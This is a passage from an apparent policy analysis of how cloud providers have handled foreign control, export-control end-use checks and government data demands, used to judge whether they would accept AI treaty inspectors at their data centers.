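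China has since loosened these rules in a few places. In 2024 the *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's Notice on Launching Pilot Work* announced a pilot program that lifts the limits on foreign ownership of data centers in approved areas. The areas are in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hainan, and the authorities were accepting applications by early 2025, according to Reed Smith's *China eases restrictions on foreign ownership*. A foreign company could therefore run its own cloud in those areas, though it would have to consider the cost and burden of complying with Chinese rules, according to Mondaq's *Wholly foreign owned cloud service in China becomes feasible*.

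AWS and Microsoft still name Chinese partners as the operators of their cloud services in China. Beijing Sinnet Technology runs the AWS region in Beijing, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) runs the one in Ningxia, in the northwest. A subsidiary of the data center company 21Vianet runs Azure in China.

### Who controls the Chinese regions

The table compares the AWS region in Beijing with Azure in mainland China. It draws mainly on Sinnet's 2025 customer agreement and Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for customers.

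| | AWS in Beijing | Azure in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Local operator | Sinnet | 21Vianet |
| Buildings and equipment | Sinnet controls the buildings, servers and network | The data centers are 21Vianet's |
| Customer contracts | With Sinnet, under Chinese law | With 21Vianet |
| Customer data | In China, on machines that Sinnet controls | In China, with 21Vianet; Microsoft says it has no access |
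| Technology | AWS affiliates develop and maintain it | 21Vianet licenses it from Microsoft |

AWS used to own more of its cloud business in China. In November 2017 its local partner, Sinnet, agreed to buy the equipment for up to 2 billion yuan, about $300 million, according to Fortune's *Amazon Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017). AWS said Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating certain cloud technology, as Fox Business' *Amazon to Sell Part of Its Cloud Business in China* reported. AWS kept the intellectual property.

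AWS still has considerable power over the service because it owns the software. Sinnet has the servers, but it would struggle to offer a similar cloud without that software. Sinnet warns customers that it can end their service immediately if a partner that supplies its technology ends or requires changes to the relationship.

Customers contract with Sinnet, and the contract gives them no rights against AWS. Disputes go to arbitration in Beijing. Sinnet promises not to disclose a customer's content unless Chinese law or a request from the authorities requires it. It will tell the customer about such an order unless doing so would violate the law or the request.

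In 2017, Sinnet emailed AWS customers asking them to delete software that bypassed China's internet filters, citing requests from the public security and industry ministries. An Amazon spokeswoman said Sinnet was responsible for making sure its customers obeyed local laws, according to Fox Business' *Amazon Cloud Customers Are Told*. The ministries could enforce their rule on AWS's technology through a Chinese company, without Amazon having to enforce it.

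American staff may be more involved in the Chinese regions than the contracts suggest. Sinnet's (2024) privacy policy allows it to share customers' personal information with AWS affiliates for technical support, although the policy does not cover the content customers store. Microsoft's playbook says Microsoft has no access to customer data in China, but it also tells customers with certain support plans to expect help from an engineer at the "technology licensor," which is Microsoft. Documentation on the Chinese Azure site describes how Microsoft support staff can get temporary access to customer data while they work on a case, though Microsoft may have copied that page from its global website.

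As with Microsoft's escorted engineers, an inspector would have to ask who can log in and from which country.

### Chinese security reviews

Azure and AWS are still audited in China, where local companies run their data centers. China's classified protection scheme sets security requirements for computer systems according to their level. Microsoft says that an organization authorized by the Ministry of Public Security tested Azure in China against two national standards and rated it Level 3. AWS's *Amazon Web Services Compliance* reports that both AWS regions in China have also passed a Level 3 assessment. These assessments are much like FedRAMP's. Azure in China also has SOC 2 reports.

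Companies must also pass a security assessment by China's internet regulator before they send "important data" abroad, according to a January 2023 passage in Microsoft's playbook. A draft regulation defined this as data that could endanger national security or the public interest if leaked or misused. Logs showing what a large AI cluster had been computing might well qualify. Treaty inspectors would probably need an exemption to take such logs out of China, which the treaty could provide.

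### Google's abandoned Isolated Region

Google Cloud has no region in mainland China. It considered opening one under a project called Isolated Region, according to two Google employees cited by the Bloomberg reporters Gallagher and Bergen. The project began in early 2018 and involved hundreds of workers. A local company or a government agency would have controlled the data centers. In China, the partner would have had physical and administrative control over users' data.

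The plan also included a barrier between the isolated region and the rest of Google's network, which holds other users' emails, documents and photographs. One of the employees said the arrangement was meant both to satisfy the Chinese authorities and to provide this barrier.

Google paused the Chinese part of the plan in January 2019 and looked for customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa instead. It dropped the whole project in May 2020. The employees said political tensions and the pandemic were among the reasons, and one of them mentioned the American measures against Huawei. Google denied that either political tensions or the pandemic was a factor. It said other approaches offered better outcomes but would not describe those approaches.

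Thomas Kurian, who took over Google Cloud in January 2019, also stopped most of its other efforts to enter China, according to a person involved. Those efforts had included talks with Chinese firms about a joint venture like those of Amazon and Microsoft. Some employees had objected to the China plans, but it is not known whether their objections affected the decision.

Google's reasons for pausing the Chinese version are therefore in dispute, and the case is weak evidence that Chinese control of the machines deterred the company. Google had designed the project to give a partner control, and it had worked on the Chinese version for about a year before then.

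### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

European customers worry instead that American authorities can sometimes demand data that American companies store in Europe. Providers have responded with sovereign clouds, services meant to keep data and operations under local control.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud on January 15, 2026, with a first region in the German state of Brandenburg. The whole service is inside the EU and is physically and logically separate from other AWS regions, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026). AWS also plans smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal. According to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*, AWS says the service could keep running if it lost its connection to infrastructure outside the EU.

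Companies incorporated under German law run the service day to day. AWS set up a new European parent company for them, and Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure* says EU citizens will lead it. But Amazon still owns the business. At the launch, Amazon added five people to the advisory board, three of them Amazon employees. One of the two independent members was Philippe Lavigne, a retired general who had held a senior NATO command.

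CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* says many are asking whether a provider headquartered outside Europe can offer credible sovereignty. AWS has tried to reassure them partly with ordinary audits. It says the new cloud already has a SOC 2 report and a report under C5, a German standard for cloud security.

### SecNumCloud, S3NS and Bleu

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, sets stricter rules for its SecNumCloud qualification. Version 3.2 covers ownership and foreign law as well as security. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU can hold at most 24% of the company, and all such shareholders together can hold at most 39%. If the provider uses a foreign company's technology, that company must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data, and the provider must be able to keep operating the service on its own.

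Amazon could not meet the ownership limits with a cloud it owns outright. Google and Microsoft instead supply their technology to French companies.

Google's partner is Thales, a French defense and technology group that owns a majority of their joint venture, S3NS. S3NS met 276 requirements to qualify, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026), and ANSSI granted the qualification on December 17, 2025. The venture's early customers include insurers, manufacturers, and healthcare and financial companies. S3NS plans to add the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI services.

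S3NS controls operations, where data is stored and who can access it. It also has access to the source code, which helps it audit the software and hardware in depth, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Thales calls this openness rare for a cloud provider. Thales has an interest in praising its own product, but a SOC 2 auditor would normally see much less.

Google sells the same general model elsewhere as Google Cloud Dedicated. According to Google Cloud, the partner's cloud handles billing, and customers' usage does not appear in the ordinary Google Cloud console. Google and Thales are also planning a German version.

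Capgemini, a consulting firm, and Orange, a telecom company, created Bleu in January 2024 to sell Microsoft 365 and Azure services in France. Each owns half of Bleu, according to Orange Business, Orange's corporate services arm, and Microsoft has no stake. Orange says Bleu needs SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification to count as a "trusted cloud" under French government policy.

Orange Business began moving 70% of its IT to Bleu after Bleu had passed the first milestone toward qualification, according to Converge Digest. ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering* reported that Orange expected approval in the first half of 2026. Orange Business planned to keep its most sensitive work on its own private cloud.

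Microsoft also sells European customers extra controls for data centers that it still runs itself, so this arrangement is closer to AWS's approach than to Bleu.

### Why the companies agreed

These arrangements can be read as proof that hyperscalers will make deep concessions to a foreign state for access to its market. AWS sold its servers, Microsoft left its Chinese customers to another company, and Google opened its source code to a French partner. None of the audits or supervisors described earlier requires a provider to give up its machines. The reward in China was not even very large, since Chinese firms already took about 80% of the country's cloud revenue in 2017, according to Synergy Research Group figures published in Fortune.

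The companies let people who answer to a foreign state run their data centers. They probably would not have done so if they could not tolerate having such people inside, which is a problem for the intrusion thesis.

The arrangements can also be read as the companies giving up one part of their business to keep foreign authorities out of the rest. According to *Amazon Web Services FAQs*, AWS customers need separate accounts for China, and an account from one side does not work on the other. Microsoft likewise describes Azure in China as physically separate from its other cloud services. A Chinese official who walked into Sinnet's data center could see the machines there but would not gain access to AWS's systems in Virginia.

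Both readings fit most of the facts. The separation is weak evidence of the companies' motives, because their hosts and customers wanted it too. China requires companies to store certain data in the country, and European buyers want a cloud that can work without America. Google's Isolated Region is the clearest case of a company planning a barrier partly to protect its own network, but that account comes from one anonymous employee.

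Even so, the second reading is the safer guide to how the companies would treat treaty inspectors. In each of these cases, the concession covers only the separate cloud. No host government has obtained a right to look at the provider's systems in other countries, so there is no example of a company agreeing to this in exchange for access to a market.

The barrier protects customers' data and the running machines better than it protects the technology. Microsoft says its Chinese cloud uses the same Azure technology as its global one. An engineer at S3NS who reads Google's code probably learns a good deal about how Google's other data centers work. The companies seem willing to take that risk with a partner they chose and have under contract, but they might be less willing with inspectors nominated by a rival government.

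### Inspectors at the main sites

If market access persuades the companies, states could offer it again. A group of countries might allow a provider to sell cloud services to their governments and banks only if it admitted treaty inspectors to its largest AI clusters anywhere in the world. A large provider could find that hard to refuse if the group included most of Europe and Asia. But many of those clusters are in the United States, whose government could forbid the visits or retaliate against the countries that demanded them.

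If the companies mainly want to protect their global systems, they would probably offer inspectors a separate site and resist visits to the others. Such limited access would be nearly useless for a treaty. If a provider had 20 clusters large enough for a banned training run and opened two, inspectors could examine both perfectly and still know nothing about the other 18. The Beijing region's records would not help, because those records cover only what happened there.

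A provider could instead draw the boundary around the machines inspectors need to see by putting its large AI clusters in separate halls, with their own network and accounts. Inspectors could then check workloads in those halls without seeing the data of other tenants, such as banks, hospitals and web shops. In the rest of the data center, they would only need to count the accelerators to confirm that there were too few for a banned run.

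The hyperscalers' experience in China and Europe would be useful for treaty inspection, since they already know how to separate one part of a cloud from another. But Gallagher and Bergen call such separation costly, and moving the tenants of an existing data center would be harder than planning a new one with the separation in place.

A treaty could not simply copy the Chinese model with a different operator. Sinnet reassures Beijing because it has to obey Beijing, so its control of a data center would not reassure Washington that no banned training was under way there. The treaty would need an operator independent of both governments and trusted by both. Neither government is likely to hand its most advanced AI clusters to such a company, which would be a much larger concession than admitting inspectors for a week.

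Local operators also complicate inspections. AWS could not admit inspectors to the Beijing region, because Sinnet controls the building and the customer accounts. AWS could explain the software, but inspectors would have to get the visitor logs and billing records from Sinnet. In France, they would have to get the records from S3NS and might need Google to explain the code. A treaty that placed duties on "the cloud provider" would have to specify whether it meant the company that owns the technology or the one that runs the machines.

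## US export-control checks on overseas data centers

China and France have put domestic companies in charge of American cloud technology. Under US export controls, American officials instead travel abroad to conduct end-use checks, in which they visit a foreign buyer to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer declared and are being used as declared. These checks can cover accelerators in a data center.

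The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these checks. It controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters often need a BIS license to ship these goods, so a buyer who turns BIS officers away may lose its supply.

### How an end-use check works

The bureau can check a buyer before it grants a license, to confirm that the business is genuine, or after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) breaks the process into five steps:

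1. **Selection.** Analysts in the United States search shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky buyers, goods and destinations. They can pick shipments that did not need a license as well as those that did.
2. **Scheduling.** The bureau notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges a date with help from the US embassy.
3. **Visit.** An export control officer posted abroad, or an agent who travels from the United States, goes to the site and collects evidence.
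4. **Rating.** The officer recommends a rating and a supervisor decides. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or that the goods have gone elsewhere. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or was not at its stated address.
5. **Follow-up.** After an unfavorable rating, the analyst puts the buyer on an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead. After an unverified one, the analyst adds the buyer to the watch list and can nominate it for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies whose legitimacy the bureau could not confirm.

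A US export-control officer checking 2,000 accelerators bought by a company in Malaysia might walk along the racks and compare serial numbers with the invoice, much as a treaty inspector would. But officers do not always see the goods. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reports that the bureau's guidelines in force that year let them inspect either the items or the records of what had happened to them.

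US export-control officers cannot compel entry abroad, just as EU supervisors cannot in Virginia. A host government can block a check by not agreeing to a date, as China did for more than two years.

### The 2004 understanding with China

American officials began checking buyers in China after President Clinton's June 1998 summit in Beijing. When they completed their hundredth check, the Commerce Department called it a good sign of cooperation between the two countries. Most of the hundred checks were on high-performance computers.

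GAO later reported that before 2004 the Chinese government restricted the number and scope of checks after shipment. In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on new terms in the End Use Visit Understanding. The text is classified, but an American fact sheet, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), says it set procedures for visits and gave the two sides a way to discuss problems. It also allowed more visits.

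Six months later Kenneth Juster, who ran the bureau, said its teams were making visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). He also said the bureau could be more flexible about licenses only for countries that gave American officials enough access.

A program the bureau introduced in June 2007 soon tested this bargain. It let trusted Chinese companies, called validated end users, receive certain goods without a separate license for each shipment if they agreed to on-site reviews by American officials. The bureau approved the first five companies in October. That same month the Chinese ministry prohibited Chinese companies from hosting foreign officials for export-control interviews or investigations without its permission, and asked the bureau not to approve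 any more companies until the two governments had agreed on how to conduct the reviews.

In the meantime, the bureau tried to use the 2004 understanding by asking the companies to get statements from the Chinese ministry, the sort of paperwork the program was supposed to spare them. The bureau had not set its own procedures for the reviews either. In March 2008 its officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of none. GAO recommended suspending the program in China until the bureau had both an agreement and procedures, but the Commerce Department said the existing understanding was enough.

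The Chinese companies had promised to admit American inspectors but needed their government's permission to do so. The US government could likewise block inspections that a hyperscaler was willing to allow.

It is hard to tell how well the 2004 understanding worked. In fiscal years 2002 through 2007, about 62% of the bureau's licenses for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China required a check after shipment, but the Commerce Department would not let GAO publish how many checks took place, saying the numbers would help people trying to break the rules.

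### The 60-day deadlines

By October 2022 China had not allowed a check for over two years, according to testimony by Kurland (2024), a senior enforcement official at the bureau. On October 7 Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, issued a policy with two deadlines:

- A host government has 60 days from the bureau's request to let the check take place. After that, the bureau may put the unchecked company on the Unverified List. Companies on that list cannot receive goods under license exceptions, and their suppliers have to keep more records.
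- If another 60 days pass without a completed check, the bureau may move the company to the Entity List. Exporters need a license to sell controlled American goods to a company on that list, and this effectively cuts many of them off.

The bureau added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List the same day and removed nine, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. One of the 31 was YMTC, a memory chip maker. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began immediately.

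Over the following year the bureau completed more than 130 checks in China. Kurland said the policy had led directly to the improvement. The timing supports his claim, although China also lifted its strict pandemic controls around the end of 2022, which probably made visits easier.

The policy puts pressure on a government by punishing companies. Axelrod said the bureau would list companies when a host government prevented timely checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022). A Chinese company could be willing to show its machines and still lose access to American suppliers because an official in Beijing had not set a date. This gave such companies a strong reason to lobby their government to schedule the check.

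The same policy did not get inspectors access in Russia, and the bureau ended up moving every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The threat of losing American goods works only on buyers who still expect to get them. The United States had been refusing licenses for many exports to Russia since early 2022, so Russian companies had little left to lose.

Sixty days also gives a company a long time to prepare for a visit. A company that had passed 500 servers to a forbidden customer might be able to borrow them back, or fill the racks with something that looked similar. Smuggling cases in 2026 involved faked audits.

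### A small staff with incomplete records

The bureau conducted more than 1,500 checks in over 60 countries in 2023, its highest total until then. In January 2024 it had 11 export control officers in nine places abroad. Three of the officers were in Beijing and Hong Kong. The 2023 total comes to about 136 checks per officer, though agents from the United States did some of them.

The number of BIS export control officers had barely changed by mid-2025. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 officers and a plan to reach 30. A month later, Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reported 11 and described a bill that would require at least 20.

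Congress has since provided money to hire more officers, but in February the bureau's enforcement chief told a House committee that its resources were "spread thin" (Peters, 2026). He did not say how many officers it had. The bureau's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would add 40 officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published an audit of how the bureau had handled checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. There were 676 of these checks. The bureau rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors found problems at nearly every stage:

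- **Selection:** Analysts had no common method. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. They worked largely by hand through millions of shipping records.
- **Records:** The auditors examined 157 checks in detail. For 111 of them, the bureau's central system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Analysts later found documents for 79 of those, but for seven they could not find even the report of the trip.
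- **Follow-up:** Seven of the 38 unfavorable checks had not led to an investigative lead. After the 94 unverified checks, analysts never put 15 of the companies on the watch list, and added 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition took almost two years.

A 2020 audit had found that analysts used inconsistent methods to choose which checks to make. The bureau accepted four of the six new recommendations. It rejected another, which called for it to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying a target would encourage officers to rush.

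The bureau also pointed out that almost 20% of the checks had ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating, which it took as proof that the checks worked. That rate suggests the analysts often picked suspicious buyers, but it doesn't show how many violators they missed. The auditors noted that officers checked less than 1% of exports. The bureau replied, reasonably, that most American exports are outside its authority or pose little risk.

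The audit covered other goods and an earlier period, so the bureau may keep better records on AI chips now. But a treaty inspectorate would need good records even more than the bureau does, because a government accused of cheating could easily dismiss the accusation if the inspectorate could not produce the notes from its own visit.

### Validated data centers

In October 2024 the bureau extended the validated end user program to data centers. Under the rule in Federal Register (2024), an approved data center could receive accelerators and other controlled equipment without a separate license for each shipment. The program was open to sites in countries where advanced chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

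The bureau presented this as an exchange. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), it said that operators who met American security requirements would get easier and more predictable access to equipment. The AI Diffusion Rule, a much wider set of controls on advanced chips, added detailed guidelines in January 2025. Together, the two rules set these main conditions:

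- **On-site reviews.** The operator had to agree in advance to let US officials visit and check its compliance, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* sets out. It also had to cooperate with audits of its records and facilities.
- **Host government assurances.** Under the 2024 rule, the government of the country where the data center stood had to give Washington assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. The 2025 guidelines required an arrangement between the two governments for operators approved in a single country.
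- **Chip counts.** Every February 1 and August 1, the operator had to report how many advanced chips of each type it had at each facility. It also had to account for chips that it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.
- **Outside certification.** Each year an assessor recognized by FedRAMP had to attest that the data center met a long list of security controls. The assessor must already have certified a cloud provider at FedRAMP's High level.
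- **Customers and workloads.** The 2024 rule called for reports every six months that would include, as appropriate, a list of current customers and a description of how they were using the computing power.

The last condition goes well beyond counting chips. FedRAMP assessors do not ask what tenants compute, but an operator in this program might have had to report it to a foreign government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* also barred approved companies from training certain advanced AI models outside a group of listed countries without the bureau's permission. That restriction is unusually close to what an AI treaty would impose.

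Some of the other conditions would make treaty inspection harder. The guidelines barred anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services from entering an approved data center without an escort. Many inspectors nominated by China would have such a background, so they would have needed an escort at all times. The guidelines also used the US government's test for foreign ownership, control or influence, which it applies to cleared contractors.

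### What remains of the program

The legal position is confusing because the data center program began separately from the AI Diffusion Rule, which later revised the program and added the detailed guidelines. The rule also placed license requirements on advanced chips worldwide and controlled some AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

In May 2025, four months after publishing the Diffusion Rule, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. The announcement did not formally repeal the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* points out. GAO later decided that the bureau had not given Congress the required notice of its non-enforcement policy, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

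The guidelines, including the chip counts and the yearly certification, therefore remained in the regulations on August 26, 2026, even though the government was not generally enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which had introduced them. In November the bureau formally rescinded the regulations that implemented that rule, which probably removed the guidelines too. A separate rule had created the data center program in October 2024, so the rescission did not necessarily end the program.

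The program's most detailed terms were in normal force for only a few months, so it is better evidence of what US officials were willing to ask than of what companies would accept. The terms show that officials considered on-site reviews, regular chip counts and some workload reporting practical enough to write into law, at least for data centers in other countries.

### The companies' objections

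American cloud companies fought the Diffusion Rule mostly over its limits on where they could build and how many chips they could send there. The rule required an American company with approval to operate in many countries to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Shortly before the rule was published in January 2025, Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, called it one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to change the rule, arguing that its limits on many friendly countries would push them toward Chinese suppliers.

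The industry also opposed rules on identifying customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Trade groups objected to the cost and the effect on privacy, and warned that foreign customers could move to providers that didn't have to verify identities.

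These complaints were mainly about losing business, so they don't show how the companies felt about inspectors. But they suggest that a hyperscaler might object less to a treaty if its foreign competitors had to accept the same inspections.

### The 2026 rules

Three measures in 2026 set out who still needs a license for advanced chips. The table shows the main checks that remain under each.

| Measure | Who needs a license | Main checks that remain |
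|---|---|---|
| May guidance | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer is | License review, with possible visits before or after shipment |
| July rule for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Buyers in the UAE, except its government agencies and approved companies | License review for unapproved buyers; bans on certain uses and users for everyone; an American export control officer in the country |
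| November rule | Data centers that supply a lot of remote computing to companies from China and the other listed places; most buyers in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | License review, checks on customers' ownership, and reports on chips going to exempt American companies |

In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a license requirement from 2023 still applied, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by putting its data center in Singapore. The guidance created no new inspections, and it let data centers already using the covered chips in good faith keep running them until further notice.

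In *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the Federal Register, the bureau approved eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. It also approved two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless the bureau decides otherwise. The bureau expects the two to become American companies by then or to apply again.

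The rule did not require any of these approved companies to provide the advance consent to on-site reviews, half-yearly chip counts or yearly certification that the bureau had wanted from validated data centers. The bureau can still choose unlicensed shipments for end-use checks, so its officer could ask to visit a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi.

The November rule also favors American companies. In the five countries, chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the new license requirement if the exporter meets reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington has thus moved from inspecting trusted operators toward relying on their American ownership. That may be reasonable for keeping chips out of China, but other members of an AI treaty would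 not accept American ownership as proof that a data center was following the rules.

The same rule deals with a weakness in end-use checks. An officer could visit a data center in Malaysia, find every accelerator in its rack and give the buyer a favorable rating, while a Chinese company rented all the machines over the internet. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires data centers to examine who owns and controls their customers. A treaty inspector who only counted chips would also miss this kind of remote use.

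The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. This is like the 2022 policy on China, except that the penalties could apply to a whole country as well as to individual companies.

### American inspectors and American chips

The checks in China are evidence against the intrusion thesis, because they show that foreign inspectors are not intolerable in principle. Chinese companies admitted officials from a rival government more than 130 times in about a year, and Beijing allowed it. The officials were checking whether anyone was breaking American rules, possibly to benefit the Chinese military.

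But each visit was limited to particular goods from a particular sale, on a date the Chinese government had accepted. The visiting officer had no right to search the rest of the site or look for undeclared machines elsewhere. China had blocked even these visits for more than two years, until its companies faced a specific penalty.

The case is much weaker evidence about the hyperscalers. When the bureau visits a Microsoft data center abroad, Microsoft is dealing with its own government, so its acceptance of the visit would not show how it would receive a Chinese inspector in Virginia. A Malaysian or Emirati cloud company that admits American officials is a better comparison, and it does so mainly because it wants American chips.

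A treaty could use the same incentive if its members agreed to sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspection. This might work well on a country that imports most of its chips, but it would work less well on China as Chinese companies learned to make better ones.

Leverage over chip supply would be hardest to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading accelerators. Those companies depend on factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so other governments could in theory threaten to withhold supplies. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Dutch government has restricted exports of these machines to China partly under American pressure. Neither government is likely to cut off American companies to secure inspections of data centers in the United States.

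## Legal resistance to government demands for customer data

American export officers want to know where the chips are and who is using them. Prosecutors usually want a customer's files, and hyperscalers have been much less willing to hand those over. Microsoft spent more than four years fighting a warrant for one customer's email, although the demand came from its own government and a judge had approved it.

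### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for the emails and other information in a Microsoft customer's account. They relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs when a provider may or must disclose what its customers store with it. Microsoft gave the agents the account records it kept in the United States. The emails were in its data center in Dublin, and the company asked the court to quash (cancel) the part of the warrant that covered them, according to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

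The government argued that control of the emails mattered more than their location. Microsoft was an American company whose staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, so no American agent would have to enter Ireland. Magistrate Judge James Francis agreed. According to Patterson Belknap's *The Government Cannot Compel Disclosure of Emails Stored on Overseas Servers*, he reasoned that the seizure would take place in the United States, where the agents would read the emails. The district's chief judge upheld his decision, and the court held Microsoft in contempt for refusing to comply.

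Microsoft replied that American laws normally apply only inside the United States unless Congress says otherwise, and that the 1986 law did not mention data abroad. It argued that copying emails from a server in Dublin was a search in Ireland. The agents could ask the Irish government for help under an existing treaty.

On July 14, 2016, a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, sided with Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney wrote in the main opinion that Congress had not intended these warrants to reach abroad. She concluded that this one would, because the law mainly protected users' privacy and Microsoft would invade the customer's privacy in Ireland, where it would fetch the emails.

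Judge Gerard Lynch (2016) agreed with the result but thought the government's arguments were stronger than the main opinion acknowledged. He urged Congress to revise what he called a badly outdated law. Microsoft generally chose where to store emails based on the country a customer claimed to live in, so an American suspect might have put his emails out of a prosecutor's reach by giving a false address.

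The appeals court declined to rehear the case in January 2017, over several dissents. The Supreme Court then took the case, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the justices ruled. The Act, signed on March 23, 2018, requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. The US Department of Justice (2018) told the justices that it had obtained a new warrant under the Act and that Microsoft's only objection no longer applied. On April 17 the US Supreme Court (2018) declared the case moot.

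Microsoft and Google had publicly supported the bill. They evidently preferred a clear duty to disclose, with a procedure for objecting, to years of lawsuits over where each email was stored.

The intrusion thesis does not explain this dispute well, because the demand came from Microsoft's own government. Microsoft was defending a customer's secrets, and it needed to reassure foreign customers after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. But it stopped objecting once Congress had settled the law. If Congress passed a law to implement an AI treaty, the hyperscalers would probably obey it too, after their lawyers had tested its limits.

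### What a provider can contest

Under the CLOUD Act's own procedure, a provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand, according to Morgan Lewis' *Government Requests for Data* (2018). Inside Privacy's *CLOUD Act Creates New Framework for Cross-Border Data Access* explains that the provider must reasonably believe both that the customer is a foreigner living outside the United States and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government." Such a government has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act and offers similar rights in return.

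Under US Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018), a judge can grant a provider's request to change or cancel a demand only after finding that disclosure would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the act, that the customer is foreign, and that the interests of justice favor the change. If the country has no such agreement, the provider can still bring an older kind of challenge based on comity, the respect that courts give to other countries' laws.

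The agreements also help foreign police by removing legal barriers that would stop each country's providers from answering the other's orders in serious criminal cases. Swire and Daskal explain that, without an agreement or another exception, the Stored Communications Act prohibits American providers from giving the contents of communications to a foreign government. AWS might therefore break American law by voluntarily giving a tenant's files to a foreign treaty inspector. Congress would have to include an exception in the law implementing the treaty.

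The same statute is less strict about records that do not reveal contents, such as how long a customer used a service. The US Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) lets a provider give these records to anyone except an American government body, which generally needs a legal order or the customer's consent. So the Act would let AWS show a foreign inspector usage records that the FBI could not get just by asking, though AWS's contracts or another country's privacy law might still prevent this.

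### Microsoft's suit over secrecy orders

A judge can also forbid a provider from telling a customer about a demand. In April 2016 Microsoft sued the Justice Department over these orders. It said federal courts had issued it nearly 2,600 of them in 18 months, more than two-thirds with no end date. Microsoft argued that the orders violated its own freedom of speech and its customers' right to know that the government had searched their files.

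In February 2017 a judge let Microsoft's free speech claim go ahead but dismissed the claim it had made on behalf of its customers. That October the Justice Department told prosecutors to justify each request for secrecy and normally to limit the secrecy to a year. Microsoft then dropped the suit.

A treaty inspectorate could avoid much of this dispute by telling tenants in advance what inspectors may see. It has less need for secrecy than a prosecutor, who may worry that a suspect will delete emails. But an inspector investigating a hidden training run might also worry about deleted evidence, and the provider would again have to keep the investigation secret from its customer.

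### What the companies told French legislators

Microsoft's legal director in France, Anton Carniaux, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry on June 10, 2025. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that, when asked, he could not guarantee that data on French citizens would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the company as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data." Carniaux also said that no such transfer had ever happened, and that Microsoft can refuse only demands that are formally unfounded, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

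Eleven months later a committee of the lower house questioned all three hyperscalers under oath. The transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), gives these figures:

- **Microsoft** said it had never given foreign authorities data belonging to a French public body. It acknowledged one disclosure concerning a private company in the past three years.
- **AWS** said no demand had led it to give the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States. It publishes this statement in a report every six months.
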